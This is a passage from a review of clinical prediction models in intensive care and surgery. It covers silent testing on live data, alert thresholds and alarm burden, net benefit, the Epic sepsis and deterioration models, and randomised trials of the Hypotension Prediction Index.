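*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) gave further details of the method, partly because it combined intensive care and machine learning, whose specialists knew little of each other's field. In 2020, *Artificial intelligence in health care* described the system as a proof of concept. It also noted that doctors still disagreed about the right blood pressure target in sepsis and how to balance fluids against vasopressors, so there was no settled standard for checking the system's suggestions.

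Later studies changed the algorithm more than the evidence. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported that 10.7% of patients received vasopressors in the first two hours after sepsis began, and that following the AI Clinician would have raised this to 14.1%. It supported its own new model by showing that patients mostly died less often when their doctors' doses were close to the model's, which has the same flaw as before. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise* (2023) added clinicians' knowledge to the learning. In the 2024 study that counted vasopressor use, the policies left patients untreated less often than clinicians did, and so moved away from the choices with the most evidence in the records.

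By May 2026, a review of sepsis tools, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, listed causal and counterfactual methods alongside reinforcement learning. Some of the newest systems, including MedDreamer and SepsisAgent, first learn a simulator of the patient and then use it to plan treatment. When Lu and Nemati adapted these two simulators to breathing support, both forecast about as well as an ordinary network, but that doesn't show whether they predict the effects of treatment correctly. Lyu and colleagues offer their side-effect, inert-drug and opposite-drug checks as a template for testing such models. A simulator in which norepinephrine lowers blood pressure would fail before any doctor saw a dose based on it.

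## Silent testing on live data and alert thresholds

A model that does well on stored records may still fail on live data. Hospitals can check for this safely with a silent test, in which the model makes forecasts for current patients but the clinicians treating them cannot see the forecasts. Patients get their usual care, so a wrong forecast does not harm them.

A silent test measures how accurate the forecasts are under usual care and counts the alerts that staff would have received. It can't show how staff would respond, and timely treatment can still make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

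### Running a silent test

1. Fix the model, the alert rule and the pass criteria in writing.
2. Connect the software to the live monitor, laboratory and drug data that it would use in service.
3. Hide the output from everyone who treats the patients.
4. Log every forecast with its interval, the time it was ready and the exact inputs available at that moment. Also log every forecast that the software failed to produce.
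5. Once the horizon has passed, compare each forecast with the measured value and note any change in treatment.
6. Later, extract the same patients' data from the hospital's archive, run the model again and compare the two sets of results.

For a one-hour blood pressure forecaster, the criteria might be that the 95% intervals contain the measured pressure 93% to 97% of the time overall and at least 90% of the time in patients whose pressure is falling, that each bed has no more than three alerts per day, and that 99% of forecasts appear on screen within a minute. These numbers are only examples, and a hospital has to choose its own before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could call almost any outcome acceptable. Zhao took a similar precaution with stored surgical data, recording a digital fingerprint of the models, thresholds and analysis scripts before running them on the test patients'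 data.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports a silent test of a model that predicts a gut infection patients catch in hospital. Over 26,864 hospital stays, the model's AUC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on stored records from the year before. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, worsened from 0.163 to 0.189.

When the researchers ran the model on archived data for the same year, any difference from the live results had to come from how the data reached the model, while any difference between the two years' archived results came from changes in patients or care. Most of the loss in performance came from how the data reached the model, even though the test ran during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Validation is not enough* reports a similar pattern in clinical AI systems already in use, where loss of calibration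 was more closely associated with missing data and delays than with changes in patients.

The length of a silent test should depend on how many events it records. If a model's true sensitivity is 90%, researchers need about 140 independent events to measure it to within five percentage points, which is more than a small unit will record in a quiet month.

### Faults that stored data hide

Stored data usually show when something happened, which may be well before the information was available to the software. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* gives the example of a nurse who enters an observation at 10:13 and dates it 8:20. A forecast made at 9:00 could use that observation in a test on stored data, but not on live data. Late laboratory results cause the same problem. In *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive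 care unit bed demand*, information from pre-assessment and booking forms was 85–95% complete in stored data but only 45–55% complete when the model ran live.

Live signals also drop out, and software that keeps using the last value then bases a normal-looking forecast on an old reading. Units can also change without warning. A lactate result of 2 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL, so if the laboratory switches to mg/dL while the software is still set to mmol/L, a nearly normal result looks like severe shock. Nie and colleagues checked their stored records for a mixture of Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures, but checking stored records cannot detect unit changes made later.

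Faults like these may not produce an error message. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of ICU deaths, reports that two laboratory variables had been linked to the wrong source and that some inputs came from after the time of prediction. An inconsistency in how missing values were filled in by itself changed the AUC by 0.13 in one data set. The program ran normally throughout, and the researchers found each fault only by inspecting its files.

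Live patients may also differ from those in the test set. When a hospital silently ran the system described in *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, deterioration followed 10.1% of live X-ray exams, compared with 20.3% in the stored test set. For an alert with 90% sensitivity and specificity, that difference would cut the positive predictive value from 70% to 50%.

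*The silent trial* describes a larger failure, in a model that predicts blocked kidneys in infants. In a silent test, before doctors could use the model, its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found differences in the infants' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent data sets.

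Some faults come from the computer system that runs the model. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes a hospital team that set its model to run whenever a patient's laboratory results changed. This overloaded the system, and the team had to switch to one run every four hours. A model that forecasts blood pressure over the next hour would be useless on that schedule.

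### A 90-day silent trial in intensive care

In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) report a silent trial in the paediatric ICU at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia from January to April 2026. The model used 550 variables from the health record to predict cardiac arrest, emergency intubation, the start of ECMO or an emergency dose of adrenaline. It made a prediction for each patient every 30 minutes. The researchers set the alert threshold in advance, at the level that had detected 80% of events in older records, and blocked further alerts for 12 hours after each alert.

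They compared P-WIN with the unit's existing rule-based warning tool and with the staff's own judgement at meetings held every 12 hours.

| | P-WIN | Rule-based tool | Staff meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events flagged 1 to 24 hours ahead | 73% | 39% | 23% |
| Share of alerts followed by an event | 4% | 3% | 10% |
| Share of flagged admissions with a correctly flagged first event | 12% | 12% | 11% |
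| Average alerts per patient per day | 0.21 | 0.12 | Not reported |

P-WIN detected far more events than either alternative, but about 24 of every 25 alerts were false. The staff flagged fewer events, but their flags were correct more often. Tweedy and colleagues accept that P-WIN's false alerts may be too many for an alarm that interrupts staff, and suggest showing most predictions without an alarm and reserving alarms for the patients at highest risk. With only 99 events, the 95% confidence interval for P-WIN's sensitivity ran from 64% to 81%, so the trial can't show whether the model really does worse on live data than on old records.

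Some requests for data also failed during the trial, and the software then used the most recent values it had saved. A typical cycle of collecting data and making predictions took about eight minutes. That is acceptable for events hours away, but it is longer than the four-minute median warning that HPI gave for ventilated COVID-19 patients. A version of P-WIN with only 12 variables detected 69% of events, and the difference from the full model could be due to chance. Since each extra input can fail, the smaller model may be safer.

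Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found no formal guidelines for silent trials and wide variation in how researchers run them. Some researchers reported measures with no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a later review, also found that methods vary. The Project CANAIRI group is now writing standards, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

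### Turning a forecast into an alert

A rule with four settings turns a blood pressure forecast into an alert. The pressure limit defines the event, such as a MAP below 65 mmHg. The required probability is how likely that event must be for the alert to sound. Persistence is how long the probability must stay that high, and the pause is how long the software stays silent for that patient after an alert.

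The width of the prediction interval affects the predicted probability of hypotension. Suppose the forecast MAP is 67 mmHg and the errors follow a bell curve. With a 95% interval of 61 to 73, the chance of a value below 65 is about 26%, so an alert set at 40% does not sound. With the same forecast but an interval of 43 to 91, the chance is about 44% and the alert sounds. Some alerts therefore mean only that the forecast is very uncertain. The screen should show the interval so that staff can tell these alerts from confident predictions of hypotension.

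A probability that hovers near the threshold can switch an alert on and off repeatedly. If four consecutive forecasts are 38%, 42%, 39% and 43%, a threshold of 40% produces two alerts within 15 minutes. One remedy is hysteresis, setting a lower threshold for switching the alert off than for switching it on. In one of Zhao's alert rules, the alert ends only when the score falls below half the level that started it. With that rule, the four forecasts produce a single alert.

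Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, count these switches and also measure how sharply the risk score itself moves. They take every pair of scores up to 10 minutes apart and average

|*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t′*)| / |*t* − *t′*|,

where *f*(*t*) is the risk score at time *t*. If the score goes from 0.3 to 0.5 and back to 0.3 at five-minute intervals, the result is 1.6 per hour. In their tests on dangerous potassium and glucose levels, the scores from a general-purpose language model, Qwen3-32B, were more than 400 times as unstable as those from any other model. Stability is worth having only in an accurate model, because a score that never moved would be perfectly stable while a patient bled.

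Zhao set limits on the rate of false alerts and, for each limit, chose the threshold that detected the most episodes without exceeding it. One limit was 0.25 false alerts per patient-hour. That rate may be tolerable for an anaesthetist watching one patient, but it would allow 120 false alerts a day in a 20-bed ICU.

### The alert load in a 20-bed unit

Suppose a unit has 20 beds and the software makes a one-hour forecast for each bed every five minutes, or 5,760 forecasts a day. An event follows 2% of them, and the alert has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The daily totals are then:

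- 115 forecasts that precede an event, of which 104 trigger a correct alert
- 5,645 forecasts that do not, of which 564 trigger a false alert
- 668 alerts in all, of which 104 (16%) are correct

Staff would hear an alert about every two minutes, and five out of six would be false. The 115 forecasts correspond to only about ten separate events a day in the unit, because each event follows 12 consecutive one-hour forecasts.

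A persistence rule might require two positive forecasts in a row. If errors were independent, this would cut false alerts from 564 to 56 and raise the PPV to 62%. But two forecasts made five minutes apart use nearly the same data, so a model that is wrong at 12:00 will probably still be wrong at 12:05. The table is based on the assumptions that false alerts come in runs lasting three forecasts on average, with a two-in-three chance of continuing after each forecast, and that the model flags each event in one unbroken run.

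| Alert rule | Alerts per day | Correct | PPV | Average time between alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every positive forecast | 668 | 104 | 16% | 2 minutes |
| Two positive forecasts in a row | 470 | 94 | 20% | 3 minutes |
| One alert per run | 198 | 10 | 5% | 7 minutes |
| One alert per run, after two in a row | 135 | 10 | 7% | 11 minutes |

Merging repeats reduces the number of alerts most, but it also lowers the PPV from 16% to 5%. The PPV falls even though the model is no less accurate, because correct alerts come in longer runs than false ones and merging removes a larger share of them. A maker can report a higher PPV by counting every repeat, so hospitals should ask what counts as one alert. Even the strictest rule in the table leaves nearly seven alerts per bed per day, more than twice the limit in the sample criteria. To get below that limit, the hospital would have to raise the required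 probability and miss some events, or find a better model.

Yoon, Jeanselme and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction of hypotension events with physiologic vital sign signatures*, found a similar problem in stored ICU data. Their model updated its prediction of hypotension every minute and at first produced 7.39 alerts per patient per hour. A second model that checked the recent pattern of scores cut this to 4.93, and a 15-minute pause after each alert cut it to 0.79. In a 20-bed unit, that would still be about 380 alerts a day. They report a PPV of 65%, but nearly half of their test patients had hypotension, so the PPV should be lower in an ordinary unit.

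### How long the pause should be

A short pause after each alarm can remove many repeats with little downside. *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (2021) gives an example with two events and a prediction every 10 minutes, in which a 40-minute pause reduces the number of unwanted alarms from six (four false alarms and two repeats of a correct alarm) to one. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) used a 30-minute pause for an ICU model that makes a prediction every five minutes.

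The pause after a false alert can silence a true one. With the strictest rule in the table, each bed has about six false alerts a day. If these come at random, a 30-minute pause silences a bed's alerts about 12% of the time, and an eight-hour pause about two-thirds of the time. A 30-minute pause usually only delays a one-hour warning, because the model is still predicting the event when the pause ends. An eight-hour pause can hide the warning completely. For short-range forecasts, the pause should be much shorter than the forecast horizon, and a sharp rise in risk should override it.

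A silent test can directly measure the risk that pausing alerts will hide a true one, because the log includes the alerts that a pause would have hidden. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) defines this "unsafe-suppression risk" as the chance that a suppressed alarm was a true one. Before the test, a hospital should set a maximum for this risk as well as a limit on false alerts.

### Net benefit

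Whether 10 correct alerts are worth 125 false ones depends on what staff do when the alert sounds. Suppose a correct warning brings a benefit *B*, an unnecessary response does harm *H*, and the chance of the event is *p*. Responding is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means that *p* must be above

*t* = *H* / (*H* + *B*).

Net benefit uses this break-even probability to put correct and false alerts on the same scale:

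net benefit = (correct alerts / *n*) − (false alerts / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

where *n* is the number of cases that the researchers assessed. Never alerting has a net benefit of zero. An alert does better than that only if its PPV is higher than *t*, which gives hospitals a quick check.

If the response to an alert is a bedside check, and clinicians judge a missed warning to be 20 times as bad as an unnecessary check, then *t* is about 5% and each false alert cancels one-twentieth of a correct one. The strictest rule in the table scores 10 − 125/20, or about 4 correct alerts a day after subtracting the harm of false alerts. If staff instead start a vasopressor at every alert, a missed warning may be only twice as bad as an unnecessary dose. The same rule then scores 10 − 125/2, or about −53, and the hospital would do better with no alert, even though the model and its accuracy are the same.

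The 40% threshold in the sample intended-use statement now looks too high for prompting a bedside visit. It would be right only if a missed warning were 1.5 times as bad as an unneeded visit, and most clinicians would probably put the ratio much higher. The same threshold could be too low for starting a drug, so one product should not use it for both responses.

People will disagree about these ratios, so researchers often plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, a method called decision curve analysis. *Predicting sepsis prognosis using deep learning with routine biomarkers*, for example, used this method. The calculation also assumes that responding to a correct warning helps the patient, which only a trial can test.

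### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. An external validation published in 2021 covered 38,455 hospital stays. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives its main results as an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have it.

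One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order comes too late to help. Later evaluations also found poor performance, including *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which tested the model in two county emergency departments.

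Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions over 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Regression with fixed weights | Many small decision trees, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients |
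| AUC per visit | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| PPV per visit, with 60% of sepsis cases flagged | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |
| Users in August 2025 | More than 100 organisations | 95 organisations with 731 hospitals |

Version 2 performed better at every site, so the 2021 results no longer describe Epic's current product, though they remain relevant to organisations that still use version 1. Performance still varies between hospitals. To flag 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold score of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied a threshold from elsewhere could get far too many alerts or far too few. Version 2 also cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, a gap that affected 10% to 30% of sepsis cases.

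The PPV per visit still understates the number of false alerts. When Wong and colleagues counted each score separately, only 2% to 4% of high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found the same gap in data from a silent run of version 2, without local tuning, at three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5% when counted by hospital stay, but 0.62 and 4% when counted by prediction, or 24 false alerts for every correct one. The usual count by stay takes each sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset, a window researchers can identify only afterwards. When Tuttle and colleagues added an eight-hour pause after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53. They think the pauses after early false alerts suppressed alerts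 closer to onset in patients who later developed sepsis.

Tuttle and colleagues' results have the advantage that no clinician had seen the scores. At Wong and colleagues' sites, an alert could lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depended on those orders. The alerts could therefore have helped create the cases they seemed to predict, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals switched to the new version. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

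## Trials of acting on forecasts

A silent test cannot show whether patients do better when clinicians act on the forecasts. To find out, researchers have to give the forecasts to some clinicians and not to others, preferably at random, and compare their patients' outcomes.

### What a trial can test

A trial can test three separate claims about a blood pressure forecast:

- Clinicians who see it give different care, such as starting a vasopressor earlier.
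- Their patients have less hypotension.
- Their patients are less likely to die, suffer organ damage or be left disabled.

A forecast of hypotension can be accurate even if early treatment fails to prevent the hypotension, and treatment can prevent hypotension without improving the patient's outcome. For example, an early vasopressor may not prevent hypotension in a patient who is bleeding, and a drug that keeps mean arterial pressure (MAP) above 65 mmHg may not protect the kidneys.

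Most trials of the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) were designed to measure blood pressure, usually as a time-weighted average. Researchers multiply how far mean arterial pressure (MAP) is below 65 mmHg by the number of minutes it stays there, then divide by the length of the operation. In a four-hour operation, 12 minutes at 60 mmHg, which is 5 mmHg below the threshold, comes to 60 mmHg·min, or an average of 0.25 mmHg.

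### Trials of HPI in surgery

Nearly all the HPI trials took place in operating rooms. The 60-patient HYPE trial was an early success. According to CTSNet's *A Machine Learning Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension*, patients whose anaesthetists had the warning system spent less time with hypotension, and their blood pressure did not fall as far. Two control patients died and none in the warning-system group did, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

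Maheshwari and colleagues tested the Hypotension Prediction Index in 214 patients at two centres. Every patient had the same sensor, but clinicians could see the index for only half of them, as described in the trial's protocol, *Hypotension Prediction Index software for management of hypotension*. The two groups had similar amounts of hypotension.

One explanation is that clinicians often did not act on the alerts. The Onderzoek met Mensen register entry for a later trial, *Does HPI with diagnostic guidance affect severity of hypotension*, calls this the most likely cause, because there was less hypotension with HPI when the researchers counted only episodes in which clinicians intervened. But that comparison is no longer randomized, because clinicians chose when to intervene and may have done so more often when the hypotension was easy to treat.

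In most trials where clinicians had instructions for responding to forecasts, patients had less hypotension. In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, which had data from 99 patients, clinicians in the HPI group began treatment when the index reached 85. The median time-weighted average of hypotension was 0.16 mmHg with HPI and 0.50 mmHg without it. However, the HPI group had more high blood pressure (a mean arterial pressure above 100 mmHg) and received more of the vasopressor phenylephrine, so some patients probably got more treatment than they needed.

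Habicher and colleagues also looked for an effect on the kidneys, which low blood flow can injure, in a pilot trial of 150 patients having lung surgery (described by Yao, Asseff and colleagues, 2026, in *Year in Review 2025*). Once HPI reached 70, anaesthetists in the intervention group followed fixed steps to choose between fluid, a drug to strengthen the heartbeat and a vasopressor. This group had fewer and shorter episodes of hypotension, but 5 of 75 patients (6.7%) had kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 (4.2%) in the control group. Eight cases are too few to show whether the treatment helped or harmed the kidneys.

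*Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* (Felippe, Pinho and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis that pooled 11 trials with 789 patients, found similar results. HPI reduced the time with a MAP below 65 by an average of 16 minutes (95% confidence interval 7 to 26 minutes). The size of the effect varied widely between trials, so a hospital can't expect a 16-minute reduction in its own patients. Kidney injury was 19% less common with HPI, but the confidence interval ran from 52% less to 36% more.

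The largest trial was designed to test whether treatment guided by HPI protects the kidneys. In *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025) randomised 958 patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan, and analysed 917. All the hospitals had used HPI before, and Edwards did not help run the trial. In the HPI group, when the index exceeded 80, anaesthetists followed a protocol that used other measurements of the circulation to choose between fluid and drugs. Control patients received their hospital's usual care without HPI.

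| Result | HPI group | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any complication within 30 days | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Any vasopressor or heart-strengthening drug | 89.1% | 76.9% |
| Median dose of ephedrine, in those who received it | 30 mg | 18 mg |

HPI clearly changed care, since more patients received drugs to raise blood pressure, but none of the differences in outcomes was statistically significant. The confidence interval for kidney injury ran from a 46% lower risk to a 49% higher one, so the trial does not rule out a worthwhile benefit.

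Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues did not measure hypotension during the operations, because HPI had already reduced it in earlier trials. They also did not record how closely anaesthetists followed the protocol. If the two groups had similar blood pressures, the trial provides little evidence on whether preventing hypotension protects the kidneys.

### Separating the forecast from the protocol

In most of these trials, the HPI group got both a forecast and a set of treatment instructions, while the control group got neither. Any benefit could therefore come from the instructions alone. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* (Akbari, Koch and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with a third group, which got the instructions without the forecast. The analysis covered 74 patients having major surgery on the face, mouth, ear, nose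 or throat. The table gives the median for each group.

| | Usual care | Protocol alone | Protocol with HPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of hypotension | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Minutes of hypotension | 46.0 | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| Time-weighted average (mmHg) | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Dobutamine, a heart-strengthening drug (mg) | 0 | 79.2 | 47.1 |
| Colloid fluids (ml) | 500 | 1,250 | 1,000 |

Akbari and colleagues conclude that HPI reduced hypotension and the protocol alone did not, because only the HPI group differed significantly from usual care. With about 25 patients per group, this is weak evidence for that distinction. The two protocol groups, with and without HPI, had almost the same amount of hypotension, so the protocol may have caused most of the improvement.

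The forecast may instead have reduced the amount of treatment needed. Patients in the HPI group reached similar blood pressures with less dobutamine and less fluid than patients treated under the protocol alone. If a larger trial confirmed this, the forecast would be useful for helping clinicians to treat only when necessary.

### Trials in intensive care

HPI has had far less testing in intensive care. The HYPE-2 trial (*Effect of a Machine Learning-Derived Early Warning Tool With Treatment Protocol*, *Critical Care Medicine*, 2025) studied patients having planned coronary bypass surgery and followed them into the ICU. It aimed to reduce the time-weighted average of hypotension during and after the operation (*Hypotension Prediction 2 Study in Cardiac Surgery and Postoperative ICU Admission*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva). Even a large reduction in hypotension would not show whether patients recover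 better. People recovering from planned heart surgery also differ from patients with septic shock.

Two more trials are registered. Edwards is sponsoring one of about 350 heart surgery patients, which measures the average duration of hypotension in the operating room and the ICU (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *HPI (Hypotension Prediction Index) Care Trial*). The other is closer to this report's earlier examples because its patients are in a medical ICU. Chulalongkorn University in Thailand plans to recruit 46 patients on dialysis, each of whom will have both HPI-guided care and standard monitoring at different times (DecenTrialz, *Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Prevent Low Blood Pressure During Dialysis*). This crossover design makes a small trial more precise by comparing patients with themselves, but researchers can't use it to compare deaths because every patient receives both kinds of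 care.

None of the three studies has the stated aim of measuring effects on survival or organ damage. Whatever the studies show about blood pressure, doctors will still need a trial of what happens to ICU patients when staff act on a forecast.

### Preventing hypotension without a live forecast

Two large trials published in *JAMA* in 2025 tested whether preventing hypotension helps patients, as forecast-guided treatment assumes. In both trials, anaesthetists aimed for a higher blood pressure throughout the operation rather than acting on live forecasts.

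In PRETREAT, researchers estimated each patient's risk of hypotension before surgery and set a minimum MAP of 70, 80 or 90 mmHg for low, intermediate and high risk. Anaesthetists treating the control patients did not know their patients were in a trial, so they were less likely to change their usual care. In IMPROVE-multi, each patient wore a blood pressure monitor for a night before surgery. The anaesthetist then tried to keep MAP at or above that patient's night-time average, or 65 mmHg if the average was lower. The figures below come from Critical Care Reviews' *Proactive vs Reactive Treatment of Hypotension During Surgery* and *Individualized Perioperative Blood Pressure Management in Patients Having Major Abdominal Surgery*. Each pair gives the higher-target group first.

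| | PRETREAT | IMPROVE-multi |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 3,247, at two Dutch hospitals | 1,134, at 15 German university hospitals |
| Comparison group | Usual care | MAP of at least 65 mmHg |
| Hypotension below 65 (mmHg·min) | Mean 28.5 and 70.6 | Median 6 and 48 |
| Patients given norepinephrine | 58.3% and 46.4% | 94.5% and 87.3% |
| Main outcome | Disability score after six months (0 to 100): 17.7 and 18.2 | Kidney injury, heart injury, cardiac arrest or death within 7 days: 33.5% and 30.5% |
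| 95% interval for the effect | 1.9 points better to 0.9 points worse | Risk 7% lower to 30% higher |

Both trials greatly reduced hypotension, but neither improved its main outcome. PRETREAT was planned to randomise 5,000 patients but stopped after 3,522 because the chance of a five-point improvement in disability was below 1%. About 29% of the patients analysed had no disability score at six months, which makes a small effect harder to rule out.

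These results weaken the case for forecasting hypotension during planned surgery. A correct forecast is useful only if staff can act on the warning, most obviously by preventing the hypotension. In PRETREAT, anaesthetists prevented about 60% of it without any measurable gain for patients. There was also little hypotension to prevent, since the average exposure under usual care was 70.6 mmHg·min, equivalent to about seven minutes at 55 mmHg.

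Acting on forecasts could still work better than a permanently higher blood pressure target, because staff would treat only when a fall was likely and patients might get the same protection with less norepinephrine. ICU patients can also have much longer and deeper hypotension than people having planned surgery, which leaves more harm to prevent, but they are more exposed to vasopressor side effects. According to Critical Care Reviews, higher targets did not improve survival overall in two ICU trials, SEPSISPAM and the 65 Trial, and more patients died with the higher target in OPTPRESS.

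### Why better blood pressure has not led to better outcomes

Ignored alerts can explain the result of a trial like that of Maheshwari and colleagues, in which blood pressure did not improve, but not the results of Habicher and colleagues' trial, PRETREAT or IMPROVE-multi, in which it did. Clinicians can also change blood pressure without following a protocol perfectly. In the trial by Akbari and colleagues, clinicians followed the protocol correctly only 70.6% of the time in the HPI group.

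Small sample sizes are a better explanation for the null results of most HPI trials. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in kidney injury from 10% to 5%, a large effect to expect from a monitor. The rate in the control group was 7%. They would have needed about 5,900 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction from that rate. Sample size is a weaker explanation for IMPROVE-multi, whose confidence interval rules out all but a small benefit.

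The treatment may also have been wrong for the patient. A vasopressor can raise MAP to target while blood flow to the kidneys stays poor, for instance because the heart is pumping too little blood. To avoid this, the HPI protocols had clinicians check for a cause before treating. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues suggest that their standard steps were still not tailored enough to each patient, though IMPROVE-multi used individual pressure targets and found no benefit.

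A broader response can reduce kidney injury in the short term. Yao and colleagues describe BigpAK-2, a trial of 1,180 surgical patients at high risk of kidney injury. In the intervention group, staff monitored the circulation closely, corrected fluid levels and avoided drugs that harm the kidneys. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 14.4% of this group, compared with 22.3% of the control group. Ninety days later, however, serious kidney problems were equally common in both groups, at about 11%.

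Harm from extra drugs could cancel out any benefit from higher blood pressure. In IMPROVE-multi, 10 patients in the individual-target group had a heart attack within 90 days, compared with 3 in the other group. The difference may be due to chance, and more patients in the individual-target group already had chronic high blood pressure. Still, researchers testing early treatment have to check for this kind of harm. In *Beyond the numbers*, a commentary on the 28-hospital trial, Passos, Melo and colleagues (2026) note that vasopressors change blood flow within the kidney and that ephedrine increases the heart's need for oxygen. Studies of past patients have linked higher vasopressor doses to kidney injury, though confounding may explain the link.

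Finally, low blood pressure may mostly be a sign that a patient was already likely to do badly. Someone with a weak heart, severe inflammation or a difficult operation is more likely to have both hypotension and kidney injury. Passos and colleagues consider this a serious possibility. If it is true, correcting the blood pressure will not remove the underlying risk.

The results of the two JAMA trials are best explained by harm from drugs, by low blood pressure being a marker rather than a cause of harm, or by some of both. The trials can't separate these explanations because patients with less hypotension also got more vasopressor. Giving less sedative or anaesthetic to prevent hypotension, where that is safe, could help separate them. If patients then did better, low pressure would look more like a cause. Whatever these trials found, doctors have good reason to treat very low or prolonged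 low pressure, because organs can't survive without blood flow.

### Deterioration alerts on hospital wards

Some alerts that predict general deterioration have had better results. Nahass and colleagues (2026) studied the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that Epic's software recalculates every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and age. When a patient reached the highest-risk category, the software notified the hospital's rapid response team, critical care staff who go to patients on ordinary wards. *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* (Becker's Hospital Review) gives the threshold as 60. According to HIT Consultant (2026), the software sent no notification if the patient had set off a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

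Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports results for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals. After the AI tool's alerts began, the share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Rapid response teams went to 37.5% of these patients, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The study shows that an alert can get a critical care team to more patients across a large hospital group, and that deaths fell over the same period. It can't show how much of the fall the alerts caused, because neither patients nor hospitals were randomly assigned to them. HIT Consultant overstated the result when it wrote that the team had "proved" that early visits can reverse deterioration. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower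 mortality*, more accurately describes the result as an association.

The hospitals also trained staff to use the score, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that the group was finishing its move to Epic's record system when it began checking the tool. Better charting alone could change which patients count as high-risk. Suppose 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients die. If nurses then chart more often, and 242 milder cases cross the threshold and survive, the death rate falls from 23.1% to 18.6% even though the same number of patients die.

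Nahass and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences in risk, which should reduce this problem. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjustment. The later patients were therefore probably less ill to begin with, and unrecorded differences could account for more of the fall. The researchers credit the combination of training, greater awareness and alerts, not just the score.

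An earlier study of the same score, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), had a stronger design. It covered 9,938 patients at one hospital and used regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above an alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be similar, except that only patients above the threshold set off alerts. The alerts were associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in a combined measure of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests.

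This design provides little evidence about patients far from the threshold. The choice of outcome is also awkward, because the 2024 study counted fewer rapid response calls as a success, while Nahass and colleagues wanted more of them. Deaths are easier to interpret, because a call is a change in care that can be good or bad for the patient.

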